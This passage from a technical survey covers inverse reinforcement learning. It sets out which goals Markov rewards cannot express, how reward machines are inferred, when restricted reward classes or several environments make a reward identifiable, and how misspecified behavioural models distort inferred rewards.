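These rates don't measure how often a Markov reward fails in practice, because people's goals are not random sets of policies. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that history-dependent tasks may be the norm, partly because people often describe a task as a sequence of subtasks. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement of how common such tasks are.

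### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the task does. They use it because learners in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

They first consider an agent with several reward functions R₁, …, R_k and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, J_k. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

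R(s, a) = w₁ R₁(s, a) + … + w_k R_k(s, a)

Suppose a parent gives one sweet at each step to one of two children, and wants to maximise the smaller of their expected discounted totals. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the same child gives totals of 10 and 0, while tossing a coin each time gives expected totals of 5 and 5, so the parent prefers the coin. Now consider a Markov reward of w₁ for each sweet given to the first child and w₂ for each given to the second. If the parent chooses the first child with probability p, the expected return is 10(w₁p + w₂(1 − p)). This is linear in p, so it cannot be higher at p = 1/2 than at both ends. Equal weights come closest to the parent's goal, but they give every p the same return, which makes the parent look indifferent to favouritism.

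Expected return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, and the proof relies on this. Suppose a reward R ranks policies correctly. The rule depends only on J₁ to J_k, so two policies that agree on all of these returns must have the same return under R. Now take any direction in which the occupancy measure can change without affecting J₁ to J_k. A small step in that direction can stay within the set of occupancy measures, so the return under R must also be constant along it. A linear function that is constant in every direction where k other linear functions are constant is a weighted sum of them, up to an added constant. The return under R is therefore such a sum of J₁ to J_k.

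The theorem implies that Markov reward functions cannot express several natural rules besides the parent's. One rule ranks objectives in strict priority and uses later ones only to break ties. Another maximises one return subject to a minimum on a different one. The exceptions are cases where the rule has no real effect, such as when every policy meets the minimum. Skalse and Abate compare the result to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in welfare economics, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about group preferences.

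### Risk

A risk-averse agent may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this preference as maximising the expected value of a concave function of the agent's total, such as the square root. The certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

Replacing each reward with its square root works if there is only one choice. It fails over several steps, because the value of a gain depends on what the agent already has. An agent that has collected 100 scores 10.25 for taking the certain 5 and 10.27 for gambling (ignoring discounting), so it prefers to gamble. A Markov reward on the original states can't express this change in preference, because those states don't record how much the agent has collected.

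Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Because this relationship is linear, it cannot add risk aversion. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the standard exponential, quadratic or power-law forms of risk aversion.

The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that the actual dynamics make impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where every state has only one possible past, a Markov reward can still express any transformation of the return. But a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct that reward, and it might fail in a different environment. One could also keep the original reward and treat the risk aversion as part of the behavioural model.

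### What the agent could do

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. One of their examples is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

A task that depends on the environment's dynamics τ can be formalised as a reward that takes τ as an extra input. In any one environment, τ is fixed, so an ordinary reward can express the task. No single ordinary reward can express it in every environment, unless the dependence on τ doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

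Suppose the robot that drives between its dock and the yard also receives a penalty of 20 for entering a place from which it can't return to the dock. While the gate works in both directions, the penalty never applies, so an observer can recover the robot's reward for that environment exactly and learn nothing about the penalty. If the gate starts to lock behind the robot, driving out and working has a true return of 8 − 20 = −12, but its return under the inferred reward is still 8.

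### What a larger state can fix

If the reward depends on history, we can put the history into the state, and the reward becomes Markov again. This works for many goals, but not all. A common reply to these examples is therefore that the designer chose the wrong state.

| Goal | What the state must include |
|---|---|
| Alternate left and right | The last action |
| Return by a different route | The route out |
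| Maximise the expected square root of the return | The return so far and the number of steps taken |
| Keep the ability to return to the dock | The dynamics |
| Maximise the smaller of two expected returns | No addition is enough |

The last row is the parent's goal. Suppose the parent tosses a coin once and gives every sweet to the winner. Each child's expected total is 5, so the parent prefers the coin toss to choosing either child directly. But under any reward, even one that depends on the full history, the return of the coin toss is the average of the returns from choosing each child, so it cannot exceed both. If the parent cared about the smaller actual total instead of the smaller expected total, a Markov reward could express the goal once the state included each child's total so far.

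Even when a larger state would work, the observer has to know what to add to it. Adding the whole history avoids this decision but is rarely practical. With two actions, there are over a million histories of 20 steps, and a table with a separate entry for each cannot generalize from one to another. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that a naive extension of maximum causal entropy IRL to history-dependent rewards takes time exponential in episode length.

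Adding the wrong memory can produce a reward that fits the observed behavior but makes wrong predictions in other situations. Suppose the observer of the alternating agent adds a clock that shows whether the step number is odd or even. If the agent never slips, a reward for going left on odd steps and right on even steps fits perfectly. But if someone forces the agent to go left on an even step, the clock-based reward predicts that it will go left again, when it actually goes right because it alternates from its last action.

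### Inferring what the agent remembers

A reward machine is a compact way to represent memory. It has a finite number of nodes and moves between them according to labels attached to the environment's states, such as the name of a room. The reward depends on the current node and the label of the state the agent enters. If we treat each combination of state and node as a single state, the reward is Markov and standard IRL applies. The observer has to work out the machine without seeing its nodes or rewards.

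*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) learns a reward machine by comparing what an agent does in the same state after different histories. If the agent's action probabilities differ, the two histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. The algorithm collects these pairs of histories and uses a logical constraint solver to find the smallest machine that separates every pair. It then infers the rewards with ordinary IRL. The method assumes that the agent maximises causal entropy and that the observer knows the labels, the dynamics and the agent's exact policy after every history up to some length.

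They prove that histories of length |S| u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes in each machine. If the true machine and the inferred one run side by side, there are at most |S| u² combinations of a state and a node from each machine, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out the steps between the repetitions leaves the final combination unchanged, so the longer history adds no new constraint.

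In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. One test used a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 256 steps, but histories of six steps ruled out every machine except the true one and copies of it with the nodes renamed.

Ambiguity remains even with perfect data. In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a forbidden one. After succeeding, it earned 1 at every later step. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it moved to a node where it earned 0 forever. The robot acted at random in both final nodes because its actions there could not change its reward. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 reward machines fitted this behaviour. A three-node machine also fitted, but it had to use the same node for success and failure. An observer who prefers the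 simplest explanation would therefore not distinguish success from failure, even though their rewards differ.

The labels also carry much of the information about what to remember. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes them, so the algorithm must also work out which cells belong to the same room. On the patrol task, histories of six steps left 1,152 candidate solutions, compared with six when the labels were known. Histories of nine steps identified the rooms and the machine up to renaming, but they produced 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to separate, and the solver received only a sample of these pairs.

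They then let the algorithm choose which histories to query, favouring pairs that divided the remaining candidates evenly. This version needed only 292,000 pairs and took about half as long, even though it went as far as 13 steps. In its better configuration, it reached the correct set of solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials. However, it could obtain the agent's exact action probabilities after any history it chose, which is much more information than an observer would get from a few demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method, and leave limited data and large environments to later research.

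Other methods require different things from the demonstrator. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, put a prior over reward machines and search for the most probable one given the expert's behaviour and its history. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that proposes sequences of subgoals and asks the demonstrator about them. It builds an automaton from the answers, adds the automaton's nodes to the state, and learns a reward over this extended state.

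All of these methods attribute the agent's use of memory to its goal. Shehab and colleagues point out that an agent may also need memory because it can't observe everything relevant to its decision. A robot without a location sensor, for example, might count its steps to work out where it is. Its actions would depend on its history even if its reward depended only on its current location, and an observer who fitted a reward machine could mistake the counting for part of the task.

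## When a restriction on the reward class helps

Adding free parameters or memory to a reward class lets it express more goals, but it also adds rewards that fit the same behaviour and may lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. A smaller class contains fewer such rewards. We assume from here on that the observer has the correct behavioural model and knows the agent's full policy.

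### Why a smaller class cannot add ambiguity

A behavioural model groups together rewards that produce the same policy. The observed policy identifies only the group that contains the true reward. Restricting the reward class removes rewards from groups but never merges groups. So if all the rewards in each group shared a property, such as the best policy in a new environment, those that remain still share it. This is Proposition 80 of Skalse and Abate.

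Their Proposition 81 makes a similar claim about distances. If a group's diameter is the largest distance between two of its members, then a restriction raises neither the largest diameter of any group nor the smallest. The printed proof has an inequality backwards, making a set's diameter no larger than that of its own subset. With the inequality corrected, the claim holds for the largest diameter, which measures the worst case.

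The claim about the smallest diameter can fail because a restriction may remove a whole group of rewards. Under the optimality model, the rewards that make all policies equally good form a group with diameter 0. If the class contains only the robot's true reward and the free-travel reward, that group disappears. The smallest diameter then rises to 0.25, the diameter of the one remaining group, even though no policy is compatible with more rewards than before.

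Restrictions matter most for transfer. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the class of all rewards on states, actions and next states and under any of the three standard behavioural models, if the new dynamics differ even slightly from the old ones, every group has a diameter of 1 in the new environment, the maximum for the STARC distance. The same is true if the discount factor changes by any amount, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. To guarantee transfer from one environment, an observer therefore has to rule out some rewards in advance.

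### What the restriction to state-action rewards removes

If a reward ignores the next state, averaging it over next states leaves it unchanged. Under a restriction to rewards on states and actions, two different rewards therefore never differ by next-state redistribution alone. The restriction rules out rewards such as the −2 for getting through the sticking gate and +3 for being stopped.

It does not rule out potential shaping, because redistribution can bring a shaped reward back into the class, as we saw earlier. The two steps are

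r(s, a) → r(s, a) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) → r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

where the expectation runs over the next states that action a can lead to from s.

Suppose the gate lets the robot out with probability 0.8, and the potential is 0 at the dock and 10 in the yard. Shaping changes the reward for driving out from −1 to 8 if the robot gets through and leaves it at −1 if the gate stops it, for an average of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. A reward of 6.2 for driving out, −11 for driving back and 0 for staying in either place is therefore in the class and fits the robot's policy exactly. If someone then locks the gate, a robot that plans with this reward will keep driving at it forever, because it gets 6.2 for each attempt, even though the true reward for each attempt is −1.

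So the restriction leaves one free number for each state. Skalse and Abate warn that there is probably no general shortcut for finding which changes to the reward a restriction still allows. They also give a class that does exclude potential shaping, the rewards that are nonzero on only one transition. This class is too small to include the robot's reward, which is nonzero in three of its four cases.

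### When a linear class leaves only one reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for classes that are linear in features. They define the shaping space as all functions of the form γ E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), which has one dimension for each state. Under maximum causal entropy, two state-action rewards fit the same policy if and only if their difference lies in this space. The difference between two members of a linear class is also in the class, so the data determine a single reward if the class and the shaping space share only the zero reward.

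In matrix form, let F have one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature. Let U have the same rows and one column for each state, which contains the effect of giving that state a potential of 1. The condition is

rank [F, U] = rank F + rank U

An engineer who knows the dynamics can check this before collecting any data. If the agent also obeys safety constraints, such as a limit on how often it may enter some region, each constraint adds a column to U.

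For the robot with a working gate, list the four cases in the order stay at dock, drive out, stay in yard, drive back. Potentials of d at the dock and y in the yard produce

(−0.1d, 0.9y − d, −0.1y, 0.9d − y)

A class with weights w₁ on staying in the yard and w₂ on driving contains the rewards (0, w₂, w₁, w₂). Such a reward is in the shaping space only if d = 0, from the first entry, and 0.9y = w₂ = −y, from the second and fourth, so y and both weights must be zero. The condition therefore holds, and an observer with this class recovers the true weights of 1 and −1.

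If driving out and driving back have separate weights, there are three features, and the class contains (0, 9, −1, −10), which is the effect of a potential of 10 in the yard. The observer can add any multiple of this vector to the true reward without changing the fit, so the extra feature brings back the ambiguity. With n states and m actions, a class that meets the condition can have at most n(m − 1) independent features, which is two for the robot.

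Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show when rewards transfer. All the rewards that fit the expert lead to the same optimal behaviour under every small change in the dynamics and any setting of the safety limits if and only if they differ from the true reward by at most a constant (Theorem 4.12). The full tabular reward class never meets this condition when there is more than one state.

One test of the idea used a grid of 36 cells with random slips. The expert earned 0.5 in each of two cells, and safety limits capped its visits to two regions. One reward class had a weight for each of the 20 boundary cells and met the rank condition. Another had a weight for every cell and did not meet it, as expected, because it contains the constant rewards. The researchers learned a reward in each class from the expert's exact behaviour, then removed the safety limits and planned again. The loss in the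 expert's objective was about 10⁻¹³ with the smaller class and 0.0017 with the larger one. The test changed only the safety limits, so it does not show how the rewards transfer to new dynamics.

Limiting the size of the weights also restricts the reward class. With a finite number of demonstrations and a weight for every cell, a bound on the sum of the absolute weights gave rewards much closer to the expert's than a bound on the sum of their squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the absolute-value bound favouring rewards that are zero in most cells, as the expert's was. A bound alone can even identify the true reward. Of all the state-action rewards that fit the robot's policy, only the true one has all four values between −1 and 1.

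### Rewards on states alone

The class of all rewards on states alone always fails the rank condition, because it contains the constant rewards, which result from giving every state the same potential. This matters only if the agent can end the task early.

Two state-only rewards fit the same policy if their difference is γ E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ and doesn't depend on the action. In each state, the expected potential of the next state must then be the same for every action. The robot can choose between the dock and the yard, so their potentials must be equal and the two rewards can differ only by a constant. When moves are deterministic, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state must have equal potential. If these equalities connect all the states, the data determine the reward up to a constant.

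If an agent can't influence the weather, the data don't determine its reward for sunshine. That reward would start to matter if the agent moved to an environment where it could choose its weather.

Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 to learn rewards that are robust to changes in dynamics. In the version with state-only rewards, a network scores each transition as g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s). The h terms can absorb potential shaping, and the learner uses only g in the new environment.

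Restricting the class to state-only rewards works only if the agent's true reward depends on the state alone. The robot's doesn't, because driving lowers its reward. Suppose the robot maximises causal entropy with α = 1, and an observer fits a state-only reward to equal numbers of its decisions at the dock and in the yard. The maximum-likelihood reward is about 1.38 higher in the yard than at the dock, and it is unique up to an additive constant.

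Suppose a guard starts sending the robot back to the dock after each step in the yard. A round trip has a true return of −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the robot should stay at the dock. Under the fitted reward, the return is 0.9 × 1.38, or about 1.24, so a planner that uses it keeps making the trip. An observer could have noticed the problem earlier, because the fitted reward predicts that the robot drives out 78% of the time, but it actually does so 59% of the time.

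### A unique answer can be uniquely wrong

The rank condition depends only on the class and the dynamics, so a class can meet it whatever the agent wants. Suppose the observer gives the robot's reward one weight on driving out and one on driving back. A reward of the form (0, w₁, 0, w₂) is in the shaping space only if both potentials are zero, so the condition holds. The unique fit is the familiar shaped reward, 8 for driving out and −11 for driving back. It ranks all policies correctly as long as nothing changes, but it may not if someone locks the gate.

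| Weights in the class | Rank condition | Inferred reward for driving out | Plan at the locked gate | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in yard, driving | Holds | −1 | Wait | 0 |
| Staying in yard, driving out, driving back | Fails | Any number | Depends on the reward chosen | Between −10 and 0 |
| Driving out, driving back | Holds | 8 | Drive at the gate forever | −10 |

When the gate is locked, policies differ only in how often the robot drives at it, so the reward in the last row ranks them in exactly the reverse of the true order. The observer with the wrong two weights has no sign of this error, because exactly one reward fits the data perfectly. The observer with three weights at least knows that the data don't settle the ranking.

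Passing the rank test is also not evidence that the features are right. Up to n(m − 1) features drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the condition with probability one, so with 100 states and 4 actions, as many as 300 random features would pass. A class that has all n(m − 1) features and meets the condition contains exactly one reward for every policy that gives each action a positive probability. A perfect fit is therefore as weak evidence for this class as it is for a full table.

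Like Skalse and Abate, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the true reward is in the class. If no reward in the class fits, their method returns the one under which the expert comes closest to the best possible score, and their uniqueness result no longer applies.

### Observing the agent in several environments

An observer who doesn't know which features matter can keep the full state-action table and collect data under other dynamics. Cao and co-authors explored this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, which also contains the earlier test for state-only rewards. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this and later work established that knowing the expert's policy under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

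The reason is that a reward that fits both policies can differ from the true one only by a term in both shaping spaces. For the robot, let the gate open with probability q. Three of the four entries in the shaping formula stay the same, and the entry for driving out becomes 0.9(qy + (1 − q)d) − d. This equals its value with a working gate only if (1 − q)(y − d) is zero. If q is below 1, the two potentials must therefore be equal, so the rewards can differ only by a constant.

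Any change to the gate is therefore enough with unlimited data, but the choice of change matters a great deal when data is limited. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 would make the following choices.

| Gate | Chance of driving out, true reward | Chance of driving out, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Opens with probability 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Locked | 0.27 | 0.9997 |

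On average, it takes roughly 600 decisions at the sticking gate for the evidence to favour the true reward by a factor of 20, but one decision is enough at the locked gate.

More environments also help show that a class is wrong. The observer with weights only on driving out and driving back would need different weights on driving out for the two gates, 8 for the working one and −1 for the locked one. If the reward may depend on the next state, changing the odds can show how much more one outcome is worth than another. In the two lotteries described earlier, the advantage of gambling falls by 2 when the chance of winning falls by 0.2, so winning must be worth 10 more than losing.

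### Choosing which environments to use

*Inferring Transferable Rewards* studies a learner that can choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. This suits a laboratory where an object's friction is easy to change but an expert's time is scarce. The reward is linear in known features, with a known bound on the weights, and the expert maximises reward plus entropy with a known temperature. The aim is to learn a reward that leads to good plans under all the listed dynamics, measured by the largest loss under any of them.

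A demonstration reveals a reward weight only to the extent that changing the weight would change the expert's behaviour in that environment. The paper measures this sensitivity by the curvature of the expert's best achievable value as a function of the weights. The curvature is zero in directions that amount to potential shaping and for rewards in states the expert can't reach. Adding up the curvature over all demonstrations so far shows which combinations of weights remain uncertain.

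The algorithm starts by going through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest information gain, the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations of weights that are still uncertain. It refits the weights after each demonstration.

Theorem 3.6 states that, with high probability, the largest loss on the list is at most of order

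d⋆ d_U / (number of demonstrations)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a similar quantity that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The result requires the initial phase to take up no more than half of the rounds, and each round to contain a limited number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects how long the initial phase must last, but not the rate afterwards. When the learner simply takes the environments in turn, the paper's analysis gives a bound with the length of the list in place of d_U. With 100 environments and ten directions, active choice would therefore lower the bound by a factor of ten.

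For an environment not on the list, Theorem 3.7 adds a second term, which depends on reward directions that matter in that environment but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the listed environments don't reduce this term.

The experiments used small environments in which the researchers could compute policies exactly. In one experiment, they generated ten sets of dynamics with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 demonstrations and tested the learnt reward under 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. Every pair of environments in the "evenly varied" lists differed strongly, while the "unevenly varied" lists mixed similar environments with isolated ones.

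| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after the initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the evenly varied lists, most of the benefit came from using several environments, and actively choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more on the unevenly varied lists. Active choice had no advantage when all the listed environments gave the same information about the reward.

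In another experiment, the expert walked through mazes with three goals of different value, and the learner could choose from 100 mazes. A learner that chose actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss as one that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. This version of active choice skips the initial phase that the theorems rely on. The version with that phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

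The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows it has no preference among the ordinary cells. The locked gate is useful for the same reason, because it shows the robot's preference about driving when driving can't get it to a goal.

None of these experiments tests a class that is too small. The features were indicators for the states and actions, and the researchers built the expert's reward from the same features, so the class contained the true reward. If a relevant feature is missing, the guarantees no longer apply, and the learner may use its demonstrations to fit weights for the wrong features.

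### Planning for every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that further data may be unavailable and further assumptions too strong. They propose to keep every reward that fits and to choose the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest:

min over plans x of max over fitting rewards r of loss(r, x)

Suppose the observer has seen the robot only with a working gate, uses the full state-action table, and knows that all four rewards lie between −2 and 2. The observer now needs a plan for the locked gate, where only the reward for driving minus the reward for staying at the dock matters. The true difference is −1, but across the rewards that fit the observed behavior, it ranges from −2.8 to 0.89. Always waiting could therefore lose up to 8.9, and always driving could lose up to 28. Driving 24% of the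 time minimizes the largest possible loss, reducing it to 6.8.

Under the true reward, the cautious plan loses 2.4. An observer with the right two features would lose nothing, and one with the wrong two would lose 10. The cautious plan also comes with a worst-case loss, which the other two don't provide. But that figure depends on the bounds of −2 and 2, which themselves restrict the reward class. Without them, the difference between driving and staying could be any number, and every plan's worst-case loss would be unlimited.

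## How a restricted reward class interacts with a wrong behavioural model

A cautious plan still relies on the observer's model of how the agent acts. Real agents hold false beliefs, plan badly and have habits. If the behavioural model leaves these out, their effects can end up in the inferred reward. How much of this error enters the inferred reward depends on the reward class, and a small class can do better or worse than a full reward table.

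### A false belief and a harmless bias

Suppose a cyclist cares only about speed, so the true rewards of the slow, middle and fast routes are 0, 1 and 2. The cyclist wrongly believes that the fast route has broken glass on it, which would lower its reward by 3, and therefore chooses as if the rewards were 0, 1 and −1. The choice probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, exactly the same as for the earlier cyclist who really did face glass and dislike it, so we cannot distinguish the two cyclists from their choices, however many mornings we record.

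An observer with a tabular class infers rewards of 0, 1 and −1, which fit perfectly. The observer has mistaken a belief about the road for a preference, and the STARC distance from the true reward is 0.87. The speed-only class contains the true reward this time, but the data are the same as before, so the fitted weight is again −0.23 and the distance is 1. A planner that uses the tabular fit takes the middle route and loses 1 in true reward, while one that uses the speed-only fit takes the slow route and loses 2. However, the speed-only fit predicts the choices badly, which gives the observer a reason to doubt it. The observer could distinguish a false belief from a preference by telling the cyclist that the road is clear, because only a mistaken cyclist would then switch to the fast route.

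Another cyclist also values only speed and has correct beliefs, but tends to avoid the middle option. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 for the slow, middle and fast routes. The bias changes them to 0.140, 0.145 and 0.715. The speed-only fit depends only on mean speed, which is 1.575 in both cases, so it recovers the correct weight of 1. The table gives rewards of 0, 0.04 and 1.63, at a distance of 0.25 from the truth. It ranks the routes correctly but gives the slow and middle routes almost the same reward. If the fast route closes and the middle route gets a toll worth 0.1, a planner that uses the table takes the slow route, although the middle one is still better by 0.9.

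With the speed-only class, a bias that leaves the mean speed unchanged has no effect on the inferred weight. Other biases change the weight, but often not the ranking of the routes. Moving 0.05 of probability from the fast route to the slow one lowers the weight to 0.78, and the bias would have to move about 0.29 for the observer to get the weight's sign wrong. With a reward table, moving 0.08 from the middle route to the slow one is enough to reverse the ranking of those two routes.

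### Where the error goes

For a single choice, we can calculate how much of the agent's departure from the model reaches the reward. Let p be the observed choice probabilities, p⋆ the probabilities that the model predicts from the true reward, and p̂ those that it predicts from the fitted reward. If the class is linear in features and contains the true reward, a maximum-likelihood fit with unlimited data satisfies

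KL(p ‖ p⋆) = KL(p ‖ p̂) + KL(p̂ ‖ p⋆)

This holds because log(p̂/p⋆) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and p and p̂ have the same feature averages. The left side measures how far the agent departs from the model. The first term on the right is the misfit, which an observer can detect, and the second is the error in the reward.

| | Departure from the model | Misfit | Error in the reward |
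|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, speed-only class | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| False belief, table | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Middle route avoided, speed-only class | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Middle route avoided, table | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

A larger reward class fits at least as well as any smaller class it contains, so the inferred reward absorbs at least as much of the departure. By this measure, restricting the class never makes the inferred reward worse, provided that the class still contains the true reward. However, the measure compares noisy policies rather than best plans. In the false-belief case, the speed-only class has the smaller error (0.48 instead of 0.73) but leads to the worse plan.

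When the behavioural model is wrong and the reward class lacks the true reward, the two errors can hide each other. Suppose a cyclist dislikes glass but wrongly believes that a glassy route is clear. The choice probabilities are then 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the speed-only model fits them exactly with a weight of 1. That weight is correct, but the inferred reward ranks the glassy route first, whereas the true reward ranks it last.

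### Four conditions for robustness

Skalse and Abate define when a wrong behavioural model is harmless. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the rule the agent really follows. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are order-equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are order-equivalent.
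4. f and g are not the same.

Condition 1 is the aim, which is that if the agent has reward R₂ and the observer infers an R₁ that predicts the same policy, then R₁ and R₂ rank policies the same way. Condition 2 ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. Condition 4 only ensures that there is an error to be robust to.

Condition 3 requires the model to give the right ranking when it is correct. Without this condition, some wrong models would pass by luck. Suppose rewards A and B are equivalent, C and D are equivalent, and B and C are not. The model predicts that an agent turns left under A, goes straight under B or C, and turns right under D. The real agent turns left under A or B and right under C or D. The observer always infers a reward equivalent to the true one, but only because the agent never goes straight, in which case the observer could not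 tell B from C.

Skalse and Abate also give a graded version of the definition, called ε-robustness, in which the rewards in conditions 1 and 3 need only be within a distance ε of each other.

In the ungraded version, when condition 3 holds, the model is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and the agent always behaves as f predicts for some reward that is order-equivalent to its own. An error in the behavioural model is therefore harmless if it has the same effect on behaviour as changing the reward without changing the ranking.

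### Errors that a full class tolerates

Of the three changes to the reward that preserve the ranking of policies, only positive scaling affects a Boltzmann-rational policy, and it has the same effect as changing β. With an unrestricted reward class, the Boltzmann model is therefore robust to a wrong β, even one that varies with the agent's reward, but to no other error. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model and its entropy weight α.

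The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. It fails condition 3 in all but the simplest environments, because optimal behaviour doesn't determine the ranking. If an observer only wants to learn which policies are optimal, a model in which the agent uses all its optimal actions is enough. But any difference in the actions used then implies a different set of optimal policies, so this model isn't robust to misspecification either.

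A more sophisticated behavioural model is unlikely to tolerate much more misspecification. For example, a continuous model whose predictions don't depend on the scale of the reward must predict the same policy for every reward. Shrinking a reward towards zero doesn't change the predicted policy, so by continuity that policy must be the one predicted for the zero reward.

Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. The same holds for wrong dynamics. The 0.5 bound follows from the earlier result on transfer. Under any discount factor other than the agent's, some of the rewards that fit its policy are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other, so any reward the observer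 infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. If we compare rewards under the agent's own discount factor, the observer's model has the same ambiguity and fails condition 3.

The robot's discount factor is 0.9. Suppose an observer with a tabular class assumes it is 0.95. The log-probability reward for a Boltzmann policy is still safe, but the observer regards every version of it shaped with 0.95 as equally good. One such version gives the yard a potential of −100. Under the robot's real discount factor, that version is equivalent to the true reward minus 5 for every step that ends in the yard.

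| | Stay at dock | Drive out | Stay in yard | Drive back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability reward | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −3.8 |
| After shaping with 0.95 | −0.8 | −95 | 5 | 96.2 |

Driving out to work now scores 42 less than waiting at the dock, when it should score 8 more. A smaller mistake can have the same effect if the potential is larger in magnitude. For example, a potential of −5,000 would be enough if the observer assumed 0.901.

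Skalse and Abate find the discounting result the more surprising of the two, because researchers often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell which one was used to produce a policy.

### What a restriction changes

Their Theorem 82 covers restricted classes. It assumes that the true reward and the inferred reward both lie in the class.

If f is robust to g when all rewards are allowed, it may still not be robust on a smaller class, even if f and g differ there. This contradicts the theorem, whose printed proof treats condition 2 as an immediate consequence of the unrestricted case. Conditions 1 and 3 carry over because they are claims about all pairs of rewards, and a smaller class has fewer pairs. Condition 2 may not, because removing rewards also removes policies that the model can produce. For example, suppose the class contains a single nontrivial reward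 and the agent's β differs from the assumed one. The model can then produce only one policy, which is not the agent's. The observer therefore has to check condition 2 separately.

Negative results also mostly hold on the smaller class. If f is robust to g on that class, then f is also robust, over all rewards, to some rule g′ that agrees with g on the class. The proof sets g′ equal to g inside the class and to f outside it. The exception is a model that fails condition 3 over all rewards but meets it on the class.

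For Boltzmann rationality, a tolerated error must therefore act on each reward in the class like a change of temperature. Errors in the dynamics occasionally have this effect. Suppose an agent can either gamble on a prize worth 10, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or pass and get nothing. The reward class has a single weight, for winning. An observer who thinks the chance is 0.2 infers a prize worth 15. The inferred reward is 1.5 times the true one, but it still ranks gambling above passing at any odds, as the true reward does.

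Theorem 83 gives the graded version, in which the negative half weakens from ε to 2ε to allow for ambiguity in the behavioural model itself. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy leave no ambiguity about the ranking, so the same proof gives ε for them.

Restricting the reward class can help with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics if it excludes the counterexamples. The class of rewards that are nonzero on only one transition excludes potential shaping, so Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discount factors no longer applies. Suppose the robot's only reward is for staying in the yard, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.9. The robot's choices at the dock then imply a reward 0.947 times the true one, and its choices in the yard imply a reward 0.974 times the true one. No single reward fits both, so condition 2 fails and there is formally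 no robustness, but any value between the two still ranks all policies correctly.

Their example for wrong dynamics is rewards on states and actions, but a full state-action table still allows shaping combined with redistribution. If the robot's gate opens with probability 0.8 and the observer thinks it always opens, a potential of −100 in the yard produces a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. At the real gate, that reward is equivalent to the true reward minus 18 for every attempt to drive out.

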